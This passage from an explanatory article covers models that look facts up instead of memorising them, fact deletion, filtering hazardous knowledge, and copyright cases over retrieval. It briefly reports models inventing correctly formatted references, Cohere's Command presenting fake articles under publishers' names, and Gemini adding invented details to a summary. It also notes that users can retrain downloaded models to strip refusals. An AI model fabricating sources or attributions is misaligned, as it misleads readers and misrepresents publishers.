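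At 2 bits per weight, a model with 360 million parameters could hold about 90 million facts of this size, if its weights stored nothing else. DeepSeek's larger model, with 1.6 trillion parameters, could hold about 400 billion. One of the databases described below has 240 million entries from Wikipedia, which is too many for the small model but under a thousandth of what the large one could hold. So lack of room is probably only part of the reason large models miss obscure facts. The theorem concerns only whether suitable weights exist, and Kandpal's group showed that training rarely finds them for facts that only a few pages mention.

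*Predictable Confabulations* (2026) tested how well models recall scholarly references. Recall rose along an S-shaped curve with a weighted sum of two logarithms, one of model size and one of how much the training data covers the topic. At the bottom of the curve, models invented correctly formatted references. Larger models recalled more references, mainly on less-cited topics. The formula explained about 60% of the variation in recall among 16 models.

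### Learning to ask instead

A model that queries a database avoids the limit. Houliston and colleagues proved this by designing such a model. It identifies which attribute the question is about, writes the matching query, copies the name from the question into it, and copies the result into the answer. It needs at most eight layers, and its size depends on the number of attributes but not on the number of people or values. The database still has to store every bit, but disk space is much cheaper than weights.

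The proof generously assumes that the database is always correct, questions follow fixed templates, and each name identifies one entry. The proof also shows only that such a model exists. In the experiments, models learned to query the database once they had more than about 1,000 facts to train on. Querying was then easier than memorising, and accuracy on new databases was stable. Models trained on fewer facts memorised the database even though they had access to it, and did worse on a new one than a model that always gives the same answer.

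Kang, Jeong and Cho (2025), in *T1*, reach a similar conclusion for the toy task of checking whether a + b = c. If a and b can each take M values, there are about 2M³ possible equations. They measure memorisation by the mutual information between the training examples and the weights, which is the number of bits of information the weights contain about the examples. They argue that this number must grow at least in proportion to M³ if the model checks equations almost perfectly by itself, but falls to zero if the model uses a tool that is always right.

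The result is hard to accept for addition, because a model that has learned the rule can check an equation without having stored any examples. It makes more sense for facts such as birthplaces, which can't be worked out from a rule. Still, small models struggle with arithmetic. In the same study, a version of Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters got worse at checking calculations as the number of calculations increased, and running code fixed most of the problem.

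Tools also make it easier to add new facts to an existing model. Odonnat reports that, for six models with 135 million to 8 billion parameters, memorising up to 50,000 new facts took many more training steps than learning to query a database. Memorising the facts also lowered the models' scores on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, while learning to query had little effect on those scores.

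### Marking facts and removing them from the loss

These experiments used tidy lists of invented facts. Ordinary text mixes facts with everything else a model has to learn, so a developer first has to find the facts. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) automated this step in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*. The same group later called the models limited memory language models, or LMLMs.

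The researchers had GPT-4o mark the facts in 1,000 documents as lookups, each with an entity, a relation and a value. A lightly trained smaller model then helped them remove lookups that the context did not support. Finally, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the cleaned examples and had it mark about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia, which produced a database of 54.6 million facts.

After marking, a sentence about the village bridge might read "The bridge opened in (village bridge, opening year → 1874) 1874". The loss includes the query but not the value the database returns. It also includes the "1874" that follows, but the model can copy that from the lookup, so memorising it brings little benefit. Search-R1 similarly masks retrieved passages, but only when training a finished model to search, whereas Zhao's group applied their mask from the first step of pretraining.

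With 382 million parameters, the LMLM was much more accurate than an ordinary model of the same size trained on the same text. A reference source supported 31.9% of the statements in its generated biographies, compared with 14.0% for the ordinary model. This was close to the 34.0% of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. Without its database, the LMLM scored 12.8%. It had also memorised less. When the researchers trained models on invented biographies, the loss on the looked-up values soon fell with ordinary training but stayed high for the LMLM.

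The three-part format is restrictive, though. It suits a date or a birthplace better than the reason a bridge closed, and the model has to word each query to match the database.

### A query without words

Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Co-LMLM*, removed both restrictions. Their model stores facts as free text and searches with a hidden state, the list of numbers that the model computes internally at each position. It works as follows:

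1. **Marking.** Gemini 3.1 Pro marks facts in 60,000 documents. Two smaller models learn from these examples. One finds the facts in the rest of the text, and the other writes a question that each fact answers.
2. **Training.** The model learns to predict ordinary text and the marker that opens a fact, but not the fact between the markers. It also learns to give the opening marker a hidden state similar to that of the matching question.
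3. **Indexing.** The finished model reads all the marked text again. For every fact, the software stores the hidden state at the opening marker as the key and the words of the fact as the value.
4. **Answering.** When the model writes an opening marker, the software searches for the closest key, pastes in its fact and adds the closing marker. The model then continues, usually by restating the fact in its own words. If no key is similar enough, it continues from its weights.

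The training combines two losses:

L = −Σ ln p(token t | all the tokens before it) + 0.25 × L_match

where the sum skips the marked facts. For one fact with hidden state f and a matching question with hidden state q, the main part of L_match is

−ln [ e^(f·q/τ) / Σₖ e^(f·qₖ/τ) ]

The sum runs over all the questions in the batch, and τ is 0.07. A second part does the same in the other direction, from the question to the facts. Suppose the marker before "1874" has a similarity of 0.80 to "When did the village bridge open?", 0.75 to "Who designed the village bridge?" and 0.20 to an unrelated question. The correct question, which is the first, then gets a probability of about 0.67. Training raises this probability by moving the marker's hidden state towards the correct question and away from the others. Because τ is small, the wrong questions most similar to the marker have the most effect.

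The questions come from the marked text, so no one has to label which stored fact answers which question. The hidden state also reflects everything the model has read so far, not just a short query. Feldman and colleagues trained a comparison model that writes its question out in words. It took 28.6 milliseconds to form each query and scored 7.5% on SimpleQA Verified, compared with 2.2 milliseconds and 21.7% for the model that queries with its hidden state.

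The index has about 240 million entries for Wikipedia and 2.2 billion after adding 90 billion tokens of educational web pages. The larger index's keys take up over 200 GB even when compressed to 96 bytes each, compared with less than 1 GB for the model's 360 million weights.

### What the database adds

All the models in the table below have 360 million parameters and were trained on the same Wikipedia and web text. The scores are percentages of correct answers, except for the biographies. The Co-LMLM results use the Wikipedia index.

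| Model | TriviaQA | PopQA (rare subjects) | SimpleQA Verified | Completing a statement | Supported statements in biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 18.6 | 18.9 | 1.3 | 50.5 | 11.9 |
| Co-LMLM | 36.9 | 50.6 | 21.7 | 54.5 | 33.3 |
| Co-LMLM without its database | 9.2 | 17.3 | 0.5 | 33.3 | 16.2 |
| Ordinary model with RAG | 42.5 | 33.9 | 15.3 | 86.4 | not tested |
| Co-LMLM with RAG | 48.8 | 51.8 | 27.8 | 86.5 | not tested |

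The third row is the best evidence that the facts moved out of the weights. Without the database, Co-LMLM did worse than the ordinary model on every question set. But it still completed a third of the statements, so some knowledge remained. Some of these answers may be guesses, since a person's name alone often suggests a nationality.

Feldman and colleagues point out that Co-LMLM's 21.7% on SimpleQA Verified is higher than the published score of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a far larger model. But Claude's score measures recall from its weights, whereas Co-LMLM could look facts up. Comparing Co-LMLM with the ordinary model using RAG is fairer, and the results are mixed. RAG did better on TriviaQA and far better at completing statements, while Co-LMLM did better on rare subjects and SimpleQA Verified. The RAG system was basic, with keyword search and four 100-word passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia,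 so a better retriever might have closed more of the gap. The two methods also worked well together.

Most of Co-LMLM's mistakes came from the search. It made 45 errors in a sample of 100 PopQA questions. In 32 it searched but found the wrong fact, in 12 it did not search for the right thing, and in one it found the answer but failed to give it. When asked who directed a film called *The Photo*, it retrieved facts about a photographic magazine. Other questions were ambiguous, such as one about the author of *Rage*, a title that at least five books share.

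Forcing a lookup before every answer raised the model's score on SimpleQA Verified to 27.6%. On PopQA, it corrected 101 answers but made 63 correct answers wrong. Deciding when to search is therefore a separate skill that the model has only partly learned.

### The training text is still necessary

A developer using Co-LMLM still needs the text that contains the facts. The model reads all of it in training, the marking models read it too, and the index consists of pieces of it. Masking covers only the facts, and the model learns grammar, style and reasoning from the words around them. The method therefore reduces dependence on memorised facts, which was the problem in the village bridge example, but it does not directly reduce the amount of text needed.

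One result does seem to suggest that a model could need less training text. On ordinary web pages, Co-LMLM with the large index had a lower perplexity than SmolLM2, a model of the same size and design that trained on about 40 times as much text, including the test pages. Feldman and colleagues warn that part of their model's advantage in such comparisons may come from training only on Wikipedia and educational web pages, the same kinds of text as the perplexity tests, while SmolLM2's training was broader. Their measure of perplexity also ignores how likely the model is to open a fact marker in the right place, but Co-LMLM still had the lower perplexity when they recalculated it with a penalty for this.

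The advantage disappears on tests of skill. Across five tests of language understanding and everyday reasoning, the averages were

- 55.0% for the ordinary model
- 55.1% for Co-LMLM
- 61.4% for SmolLM2

Leaving facts out did not hurt performance on these tests, but it did not make up for the smaller amount of text either. It also did not improve other abilities, though by the capacity argument one might expect it to, because it frees weights that would otherwise store facts. Models this small may have trained on too little text to use the freed capacity.

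The database also needs wide coverage. With only the Wikipedia entries, Co-LMLM did badly on general web pages, and adding entries from the web corrected this. A developer who wants the model to handle the range of subjects on the web still has to collect text about them.

Marking that text introduces errors. In a check of 25 Wikipedia documents, the smaller models missed only 19 of 723 facts, but about a quarter of their 790 annotations had some fault. Many marked something that was not a fact. A few of the generated questions revealed information from later in the document, which can teach the model facts that the method was supposed to keep out of its weights. The group has so far published results only for small models, so it is unclear whether a model hundreds of times larger, with ample room for facts, would gain as much.

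### Deleting a fact

Atlas could already answer from newer facts after researchers swapped its copy of Wikipedia for a newer one. When each fact is a separate database entry, a developer can also correct or delete a single fact. This is difficult with ordinary models, because training a model to forget one fact also changes weights that it uses for others.

The usual test of forgetting is TOFU, which has 200 invented authors with 20 questions and answers about each. A model first learns about all of them, then has to forget some. TOFU compares it with a model that never trained on the forgotten authors. The forgetting counts as successful if a statistical test finds no significant difference between the two models' answers (p > 0.05). A separate utility score measures whether the model can still answer questions about the remaining authors, real authors and the world.

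Zhao's group, and later Feldman's, deleted the database entries for 5% of the authors. Both models passed the forgetting test with no loss of utility. The main comparison method was negative preference optimisation, which trains a model further to make unwanted answers less likely. It lowered utility and worsened answers about authors the model was supposed to remember.

However, TOFU is an easy test for this method because it uses fictitious authors whose details appear nowhere else in the database, and the researchers know exactly which entries to delete. A real person's address could appear in dozens of differently worded entries, and a model could also infer it from other facts in the database. A p-value above 0.05 also shows only that the test did not detect a difference. The results support deletion as a precise way to remove a known entry that takes little computation, but finding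 every trace of a fact among 2.2 billion entries would be a much larger task.

### Memory made of parameters

A text database takes up a lot of space, and the model has to read the text it retrieves. Other researchers store facts as learned parameters, separate from the rest of the model. *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*, by Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues at Apple (2026), describes such a system, designed with phones' limited fast memory in mind.

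The researchers sorted 3.2 billion web documents into 16 clusters by topic, then split each cluster into 16 smaller ones, and repeated this until they had four levels. Clusters can have their own blocks of parameters. To choose the blocks for a question, the software embeds the question and compares it with 16 cluster centres at each level, for a total of 64 comparisons. It then adds the matching blocks to the model's feed-forward layers, where earlier research suggests that models store most of their factual knowledge. In training, a document updates only the main model and the blocks for its own clusters, so text on other subjects is less likely to overwrite what a block has learned.

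If a block at level l has size sₗ, then

fetched parameters = s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄

total parameters = 16s₁ + 256s₂ + 4,096s₃ + 65,536s₄

In the smallest system, a model with 160 million parameters fetches 18 million more from a store of 4.6 billion. The store's block sizes are in the ratio 256 : 64 : 16 : 0, which makes the store 256 times as large as the part the model fetches.

The table gives average scores on seven tests that depend on specific knowledge. In the middle column, the model uses one general block of the same size for every question. This separates the benefit of fetching the right block from the benefit of extra parameters and further training.

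| Main model (parameters) | Before adding memory (%) | With a general block (%) | With fetched blocks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 34.1 | 35.7 | 40.3 |
| 410 million | 40.9 | 41.8 | 45.9 |
| 1.4 billion | 49.7 | 51.3 | 54.9 |

Choosing the right blocks accounted for most of the improvement at every size. The effect was largest for rare facts. The largest model's accuracy rose from 17% to 83% on the atomic numbers of the elements that appear least often in the training text.

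The fetched blocks also scored higher than simple RAG. In a separate comparison, the 410-million-parameter model scored 38.5% alone, 41.6% with Wikipedia passages, 44.5% with fetched blocks and 45.7% with both. The version with blocks had trained on twice as much text, but this probably explains little of its lead, since the same extra training without blocks added only 0.2 points in the main experiment. Retrieving from the web pages that the models had trained on did not help. Fang and colleagues got large gains this way, but with much larger models and a reranker.

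The model in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) fetches memory in smaller pieces. It uses the last few tokens as an address in a large table of learned vectors, so it can look up a familiar name or phrase without recomputing its meaning in every layer. Feldman and colleagues classify this as a design whose memory people cannot directly inspect or edit.

The same is true of Apple's blocks. A developer can remove a block, but cannot check whether it contains the year a bridge opened or change that year from 1880 to 1874. Removing a block also removes everything else the model learned from that cluster. When Pouransari and colleagues blocked the best-matching sixteenth of the memory, accuracy on atomic numbers fell from 70% to 20%. This shows that the knowledge was in a particular place, but blocking part of the memory is much less precise than deleting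 one line of text.

These designs also depend on large training collections. The blocks contain only what the model learned from documents, and Apple trained its models on about 2.2 trillion tokens. The approach reduces the fast memory and computation needed to run a model, but not the amount of text needed to train it.

### Hazardous knowledge

Keeping knowledge out of the weights could also make models safer. Developers cannot take back a model's weights once they have released them for download, and users can retrain the model to remove its refusals. Information the model never learned is harder to get out of it.

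In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) filtered text on hazardous subjects out of the pretraining data. The resulting models lacked this knowledge, and it was hard to add through further training, but they could still use it when someone supplied it in the context.

This limit follows from the main benefit of external knowledge. The model in Houliston's proof works with any correct database in the right format, including one it has never seen. A general skill at reading and using documents does not depend on who chose the documents. If a developer filters information out of the training text but leaves that skill intact, a user can still connect the model to another source of the information.

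LMLMs would offer less protection than filtering if developers used them as they are. Their training masks short facts, such as names, dates and quantities, from the loss, but hazardous knowledge also includes procedures and explanations, which would mostly not be masked. The masked facts would remain readable in the database until someone deleted them. However, a readable database makes it possible to check what the system contains, which is very hard with ordinary weights.

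Separate blocks of parameters could cover procedures as well as facts. Pouransari and colleagues suggest restricting access to some blocks while releasing the main model, although they present only the atomic-number experiment as early evidence. They also describe a related design, *Memorization Sinks* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2025), which reserves some of the model's neurons for memorised text and discards them before the model is used. Both designs still depend on how documents are sorted, because removing the restricted part leaves the knowledge in place if a hazardous document ends up in an ordinary cluster or the main model learns the same material from elsewhere.

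The protection any of these methods gives depends on who controls the sources. A company that runs the model on its own servers can block certain searches and remove documents from the datastore. The user of a downloaded model controls both the searches and the datastore, so leaving facts out of the weights helps only to the extent that they are hard to find elsewhere. Facts scattered across many obscure documents may be hard to find, but search agents are getting better at finding and combining such documents, so the protection is likely to weaken.

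## Does retrieval let developers avoid training on copyrighted text?

Keeping text outside the weights might also solve a legal problem. Developers have trained most large language models partly on text they had no licence for, and they cannot reliably remove a novel or a news article from the weights afterwards. In *SILO Language Models*, Min, Gururangan and colleagues (2023) proposed training a model only on text that is free to use and putting riskier text, such as copyrighted books and news, in a datastore that the model searches while it writes. The developer can then trace a prediction to its source, credit the owner and delete a document on request.

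Moving legally risky text out of the training data and into a retrieval datastore helps only if the model does well without training on that text, and if copying text into a datastore is legally safer than training on it. The evidence on model performance is mixed but improving. The legal advantage looks doubtful, because some of the most detailed official opinions so far treat retrieval as riskier than training.

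### Training on text that is free to use

Min and colleagues collected 228 billion tokens from 17 mostly English sources and sorted them by licence:

- **Public domain** (31 billion tokens): mainly court decisions, plus some books whose copyright has expired.
- **Permissive software licences** (68 billion): mainly code, plus some online discussions and mathematics problems.
- **Attribution licences** (129 billion): scientific papers, Wikipedia and question-and-answer sites, which anyone may reuse if they credit the author.

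The researchers left the third group out of their main experiments because it is unclear how a model should credit its sources. On one strict reading, every output would need a complete list of the sources that contributed heavily to it. They therefore trained the main model on 99.6 billion tokens that did not include Wikipedia. Even the public domain varies by country, and some books that are free to use in the United States are still in copyright elsewhere.

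The narrow range of this text was a bigger problem than its size. Code made up 59% of it and legal text 27%. It included only 2.9 billion tokens of books, 0.2 billion of news, and no general web pages. The Pile, a conventional collection of 332 billion tokens that includes a lot of copyrighted material, has 47 billion tokens of books and 83 billion of web text.

Min's group trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the open collection and compared it with a Pythia model of about the same size trained on the Pile. The two performed about equally on the kinds of text that both had trained on. On court opinions, the open model had a perplexity of 5.7 and Pythia 5.6, and on old books the open model was slightly better. On news, the open model did much worse, with a perplexity of 23.3 compared with Pythia's 12.0. The less a type of text resembled the open collection, the further the open model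 fell behind.

### How much the datastore made up for

The researchers then gave the open model a datastore for each type of text on which it was weak, with up to a billion tokens of similar material. They tested kNN-LM, which adjusts the model's output probabilities directly, and a design that puts a retrieved block of text into the context, as RAG does. The table gives perplexities and the share of the gap to Pythia that each design closed. For Wikipedia, kNN-LM closed (20.3 − 14.5) / (20.3 − 9.1), or 52%. A share above 100% means the open model with retrieval did better than Pythia.

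| Type of text | Open model alone | With kNN-LM | Pythia | Gap closed by kNN-LM | Gap closed by text in context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 2.7 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 100% | 100% |
| Grant abstracts | 19.2 | 15.0 | 11.1 | 52% | 9% |
| Wikipedia | 20.3 | 14.5 | 9.1 | 52% | 8% |
| News | 23.3 | 8.0 | 12.0 | 135% | 58% |
| Books | 19.3 | 17.4 | 12.6 | 28% | 10% |
| Emails | 13.2 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 116% | 68% |
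| Product reviews | 34.9 | 26.0 | 23.0 | 75% | 10% |
| Clinical notes | 19.0 | 6.6 | 13.1 | 210% | 58% |
| Average | 19.0 | 12.0 | 11.3 | 91% | 27% |

The 91% average makes the result look more even than it is. It is calculated from average perplexities, so very large gains on clinical notes, news and emails offset shortfalls elsewhere. These texts probably gained so much because they repeat a lot of wording. If every result better than Pythia's is capped at 100%, the mean share falls to about 76%. Books gained least from kNN-LM, and they are among the texts that developers have most reason to keep out of training.

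The last column matters more for current systems, most of which put retrieved text in the context. That method closed only 27% of the gap, because a model that has seen little news or fiction is also bad at using a retrieved passage of it. The figure is probably too low for a modern system, since the model was small and read only one passage, which it found by keyword search. But the test was also easier than real use in one way, because each datastore held text from the same source as the test, while a real system would have to search one datastore for everything.

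Pythia, the conventionally trained model, also improved with a datastore, so it kept its lead when both models could retrieve. To find out why, Min and colleagues replaced parts of their system with Pythia. Using Pythia to predict the text helped a lot, but using it only to search the datastore helped little. This fits the results on pretraining and retrieval, in which a datastore supplied facts more easily than skill with language.

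Deleting novels from the datastore removed most of their effect on the model's predictions. The researchers tested the model on each of the seven Harry Potter novels while the datastore held the other six. Perplexity averaged 17.4 without a datastore and 12.9 with those six novels in it. When the researchers deleted them, it rose to 16.5, which reversed 80% of the improvement. Developers can also use the datastore to trace a prediction to its source. In one example, the software traced the name of the wizards' prison in the sixth novel to a passage in the fourth. As with databases of separate facts, though, deleting one copy of a text does not remove quotations from it in other documents.

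### Larger collections of open text

Openly licensed collections have grown since 2023. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) presents 8 terabytes of openly licensed text, very roughly 2 trillion tokens. Its developers trained two models with 7 billion parameters each, Comma v0.1-1T on 1 trillion tokens and Comma v0.1-2T on 2 trillion. They found these models comparable to others trained on the same amount of unlicensed text. Common Corpus, a multilingual collection from the French company Pleias, also has about 2 trillion tokens.

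The Comma result suggests that open text can now be about as useful, token for token, as ordinary training text, but there is much less of it. DeepSeek trained its larger model on 33 trillion tokens, more than 16 times the two trillion used for the larger Comma model. Two trillion is also less than 1% of the 300 trillion tokens that Epoch AI estimated for all usable public text. Training on the same text several times would not close a gap of that size.

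Synthetic text could add to the supply of training data, and several developers already use a lot of it. The legal benefit is less clear if the model that generates the text was itself trained on scraped pages, because the new model then still depends on those pages indirectly. To avoid this, a developer would have to generate the text with a model such as Comma, which is much weaker than the models developers usually use for this purpose.

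An obvious next experiment would be to combine a model like Comma with a large datastore and a modern retriever. Such a model would be much stronger than SILO's and would rely less on the datastore for basic command of news or fiction. It would still need the datastore for recent events and for facts that appear only in copyrighted sources.

### Letting owners withdraw their part of a model

*FlexOlmo* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, instead lets the owners of restricted text do the training themselves. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which contains several alternative sets of weights, called experts, and a router that chooses which of them process each token. Developers normally train all the experts together. With FlexOlmo, each owner trains an expert on its own computers and hands over the weights but not the text. The developers then combine the experts without joint training,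 using a router that takes account of the subject area of each expert's data.

If an owner later withdraws, the operator can leave out that owner's expert without retraining the rest of the model. The largest version has 37 billion parameters, of which 20 billion are active at a time. Adding the owners' experts to a general one trained on public data improved results by a relative average of 41% over 31 tasks, so a score of 40 would rise to about 56.

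FlexOlmo still trains on copyrighted text, but it gives owners a reason to agree, because they keep their text and can change their minds. Its main weakness compared with a datastore is that a newspaper wanting to remove one article would have to retrain its expert or withdraw it entirely. Apple's memory blocks have a similar limitation. A single cookbook would also be too little text to train a useful expert. The general expert raises the original legal question again, because text that is public on the web doesn't necessarily have an open licence.

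### Retrieval makes copies too

A developer who moves an article from the training collection to a datastore still copies it. Software copies the article into the index and then into the model's context, and the answer may repeat its wording. Training also starts with a copy, but it mixes the article with billions of others, and most outputs do not resemble any one of them. A retrieval system picks an article because it answers the question, then immediately uses it to write the answer.

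Min and colleagues did not claim that SILO removed all legal risk. A developer might still need permission to put a work in the datastore, and the model could copy passages from it. They thought that being able to credit sources and delete works from the datastore would strengthen a defence of fair use, the American rule that permits some copying without a licence. Courts weigh the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, the amount copied and the effect on the market for the original. A use is more likely to qualify as fair if it is transformative, meaning that it has a new purpose or character.

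In May 2025, the US Copyright Office compared training and retrieval in the pre-publication version of the third part of its report *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*. In its view, training a general model on a large and varied collection will often be transformative. It considered retrieval less likely to be transformative when the system summarizes or abridges works such as news articles instead of linking to them. The Office's view does not bind courts, but it conflicts with the assumption behind SILO that copyrighted text is safer in a datastore than in the training data.

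The law on training is not settled either. In November 2026, publishers who say that OpenAI used 10.8 million of their works were still waiting for a ruling on fair use (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). The US government has supported the developers, arguing that training on copyrighted text should not expose them to broad liability (Law360, *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*). A developer that moves copyrighted text from its training data into a datastore might therefore give up a fairly strong defence for a weaker one.

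### American lawsuits over retrieved answers

Fourteen publishers, including Condé Nast, The Atlantic and the Guardian, are suing Cohere, a Canadian developer whose Command models can retrieve web pages. The publishers submitted 75 answers from Command. They say 50 include word-for-word copies and the other 25 mix copying with close paraphrase. In one example, Command allegedly reproduced eight of the ten paragraphs of a New Yorker article about undecided voters, with very minor changes. The publishers also say that a feature of the software displayed full copies of retrieved articles, including some paywalled ones.

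Cohere asked the court to dismiss the part of the claim about summaries, arguing that a summary puts facts into new sentences. The judge refused in November 2025. McMahon (2025) explained in *Decision and Order Denying Defendant's Partial Motion to Dismiss* that Cohere may republish the facts in an article, but copyright protects the writer's original presentation of them. A summary could infringe if it copies enough of the article's phrasing, organisation and style. Cohere cited an earlier case to argue that copying about 20% of an article is generally acceptable, but McMahon pointed out that the court in that case had refused to set such a rule.

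A judge must assume at this stage that the publishers' allegations are true, so the order means only that a jury could find infringement. It also doesn't decide the legal status of the index. Cohere had not asked the court to dismiss the claims over training, crawling websites for retrieval or word-for-word copies, as the trade body News/Media Alliance noted in *Judge Denies Cohere Motion to Dismiss*.

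When retrieval was switched off and someone asked for a particular article, Command often generated fake text and presented it under the publisher's name, according to the complaint. The publishers are suing over this as trademark infringement. Retrieval can therefore reduce the risk of false attribution while increasing the risk of copying.

The New York Times and the Chicago Tribune sued Perplexity, a company that answers questions from live web searches, in December 2025. Perplexity responded in April 2026 with its *Consolidated Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendant's Motions to Dismiss*. It argued that nobody owns facts, that its answers link to their sources, and that its users, not the company, make any copies. The last argument relies on a 2008 appeals court ruling about the cable company Cablevision's remote video recorder. The court held that customers made the recordings when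 they chose what to record, although Cablevision owned and ran the equipment. Perplexity argued that its users likewise make any copies when they ask for a detailed summary of an article.

The comparison fits better when a user pastes in a link and asks for a summary than when a user asks for a bridge's opening date, because in the second case Perplexity's software, not the user, chooses which pages to fetch. Perplexity responds that the 2008 ruling applied even though the cable company determined which programmes were available to record. It has made a similar argument about automated answers in a case that CNN brought, as reported in *AI Co. Perplexity Moves To Trim CNN Infringement Suit*, Law360.

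The newspapers also allege that Perplexity infringed their copyright by crawling their websites and copying articles into its search index. This claim matters most for SILO, and it would remain even if the court granted this motion in full, because the motion does not cover it. Perplexity left its fair use defence for later.

Dow Jones, which publishes The Wall Street Journal, and the publisher of the New York Post brought an earlier case against Perplexity. Their complaint also concerns the database behind the answers, which Loeb & Loeb's *Dow Jones & Company Inc. v. Perplexity AI Inc* (2025) describes as a collection of articles, websites and journals that Perplexity considers trustworthy. In August 2025, the court refused to dismiss the case, but it decided only that a New York court could hear it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity AI Can't Escape Dow Jones Training Copyright Suit*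 (2025). In April 2026, the court ordered Perplexity to hand over seven more months of user logs, as Moreno (2026) reported in *Dow Jones Wins Order For More Months Of Perplexity AI Logs*. The publishers could use the logs to find out how often real users receive long extracts from articles, which they cannot learn from their own test questions.

### The first European case

The first case about generative AI at the Court of Justice of the European Union is mainly about retrieval. Like Company, which runs several Hungarian websites, says Google's chatbot Gemini infringed a right that EU law gives press publishers over the online use of their articles. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, the court's adviser on the case, published his proposed ruling on 3 November 2026.

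*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) treats retrieval, but not training, as an online use of an article. Szpunar calls the questions about training hypothetical, partly because nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. He still takes the provisional view that an EU exception for text and data mining generally permits training, though publishers can opt out of the exception.

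The court summarised his test for retrieval in *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026). Retrieving an article and using it in an answer can infringe the publisher's right in either of two ways:

- The chatbot gets the article unlawfully, for example by evading a paywall.
- The answer reuses the article's form of expression so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original.

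Copyright does not protect facts, so a chatbot could read a report on a village bridge's anniversary and state that the bridge opened in 1874. It could infringe copyright if it retold the reporter's account at length in a recognisable form, even if it changed the words.

Like Company's own example, a Gemini summary of an article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton, may fail the test. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the summary included the dimensions of a special pool and critics' objections, neither of which was in the article. Invented details are not copied from the article, so a publisher can find it harder to sue over an inaccurate summary than an accurate one.

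Szpunar also differed from Perplexity on who is responsible. He would hold the chatbot's provider liable if this kind of reuse is inherent in its business model, or if it has not taken credible and effective measures against it. He rejected Google's argument that publishers who put articles online for free have implicitly agreed to let chatbots reuse them. In a Belgian case later that month, he argued that a platform's reuse of an article already online is a separate act that needs the publisher's permission (*Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation*, Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026). This would undercut another of Google's arguments, described in Stephenson Harwood's *CJEU to rule on AI and copyright in a landmark case*, that Gemini reaches no new public because the articles were already accessible.

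The judges have yet to rule and do not have to follow Szpunar. Bonadio and Guadamuz (2026) would draw the line elsewhere. In *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, a study that Google funded, they argue that the right does not cover summaries that paraphrase very short extracts. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, objects that Szpunar's reasoning assumes publishers can bargain with companies like Google, although no competition authority has found that they can.

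### Search results, links and lost visits

Developers can point out that search engines have copied the web into indexes for decades. Their most helpful American precedent is probably the 2015 appeal ruling on Google Books, which held that Google could scan millions of books to make them searchable and show short snippets, partly because the snippets were a poor substitute for the books. The ruling supports keeping an index, but offers less support for using it to write full answers.

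Publishers base much of their case on this difference. As Szpunar summarises their position, chatbots take articles without permission or payment and produce summaries that may replace the articles and reduce the publishers' income. Like Company's sites are free to read and earn money from advertising, so the company loses income when an answer makes a visit unnecessary. A conventional search result has a much weaker effect, because the reader usually has to open the page to get more than a line or two.

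Linking to sources is only a partial defence. Perplexity emphasises that users can click through to the sources, and Min and colleagues expected that crediting sources would help developers in court. But a link also identifies the article that the system used, whereas with an ordinary model a publisher first has to show that its text was in the training data. The lawyer James Rubinowitz told Bloomberg Law that Perplexity probably "shot itself in the foot" by making its sources easy to trace (*News Outlets' Perplexity AI Suits Strike at Existential Threat*).

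Publishers have difficulty challenging short factual answers, which may use nothing that copyright protects. News organisations that sue over training face the same problem. According to experts quoted in Law360's *News Orgs Need To Show AI Uses More Than Just Facts*, these organisations must show either that chatbots use their prose or that AI is diluting the market for human journalism.

Retrieval helps developers most, legally, with isolated facts, such as the year a bridge opened, provided they have lawful access to the page. It helps much less when users want what is distinctive about a copyrighted work, such as a critic's argument or a reporter's account. A developer that keeps such works out of training may still need a licence to build answers from them.

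## Has retrieval lowered the demand for scraped text?

The most direct evidence of demand for scraped text is how often AI companies' crawlers visit websites and for what purpose. So far, it does not show the lasting decline in crawling for training that would follow if retrieval were replacing training text. Such crawling dipped in the second half of 2025 but was probably higher in the summer of 2026 than a year earlier. Crawling to answer users' questions has grown quickly since 2025, so retrieval seems to have created a second source of demand for web pages.

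### What crawlers come for

A crawler is a program that fetches web pages automatically. Cloudflare, a company whose network carries traffic for more than 20% of websites, sorts AI crawlers by what their operators do with the pages. Lee and Becker, in *Your site, your rules*, describe three main purposes:

- **Training.** The crawler takes text to train or fine-tune a model.
- **Search.** The crawler builds an index in advance, which a search engine or chatbot later uses to answer questions.
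- **User requests.** The crawler fetches a page because one person has just asked for something, and that person is often waiting for the result.

OpenAI runs separate crawlers for training (GPTBot), its search index (OAI-SearchBot) and users' requests (ChatGPT-User). The last two are retrieval crawlers. Anthropic divides the work in the same way. Google, Microsoft and Apple use mixed crawlers, which collect pages for both search and training. In *Content Independence Day, one year on*, Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear complain on Cloudflare's behalf that website owners can't tell whether a visit from Google's crawler, Googlebot, is for search or training.

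Training, live retrieval and search indexing differ in how often they need the same page. A developer can fetch a page on the history of a village bridge once, store it and train several models on the copy. A chatbot that reads live pages may fetch it every time someone asks about the bridge. If 500 people ask in a year, the website could record one training request and 500 retrieval requests for the same page. Search indexing falls in between. According to Conroy's *Making AI search smarter*, a crawler might fetch a page once for thousands of answers, or fetch it repeatedly for none. Cloudflare's data suggest that more than half of the crawling by well-behaved bots goes to pages that haven't changed since the last visit.

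The number of requests is a poor measure of how much text a developer needs. Many retrieval requests replace visits that people used to make themselves by clicking on search results. An increase in retrieval crawling can come entirely from this change in habits, with no effect on training.

### Two counts that seem to disagree

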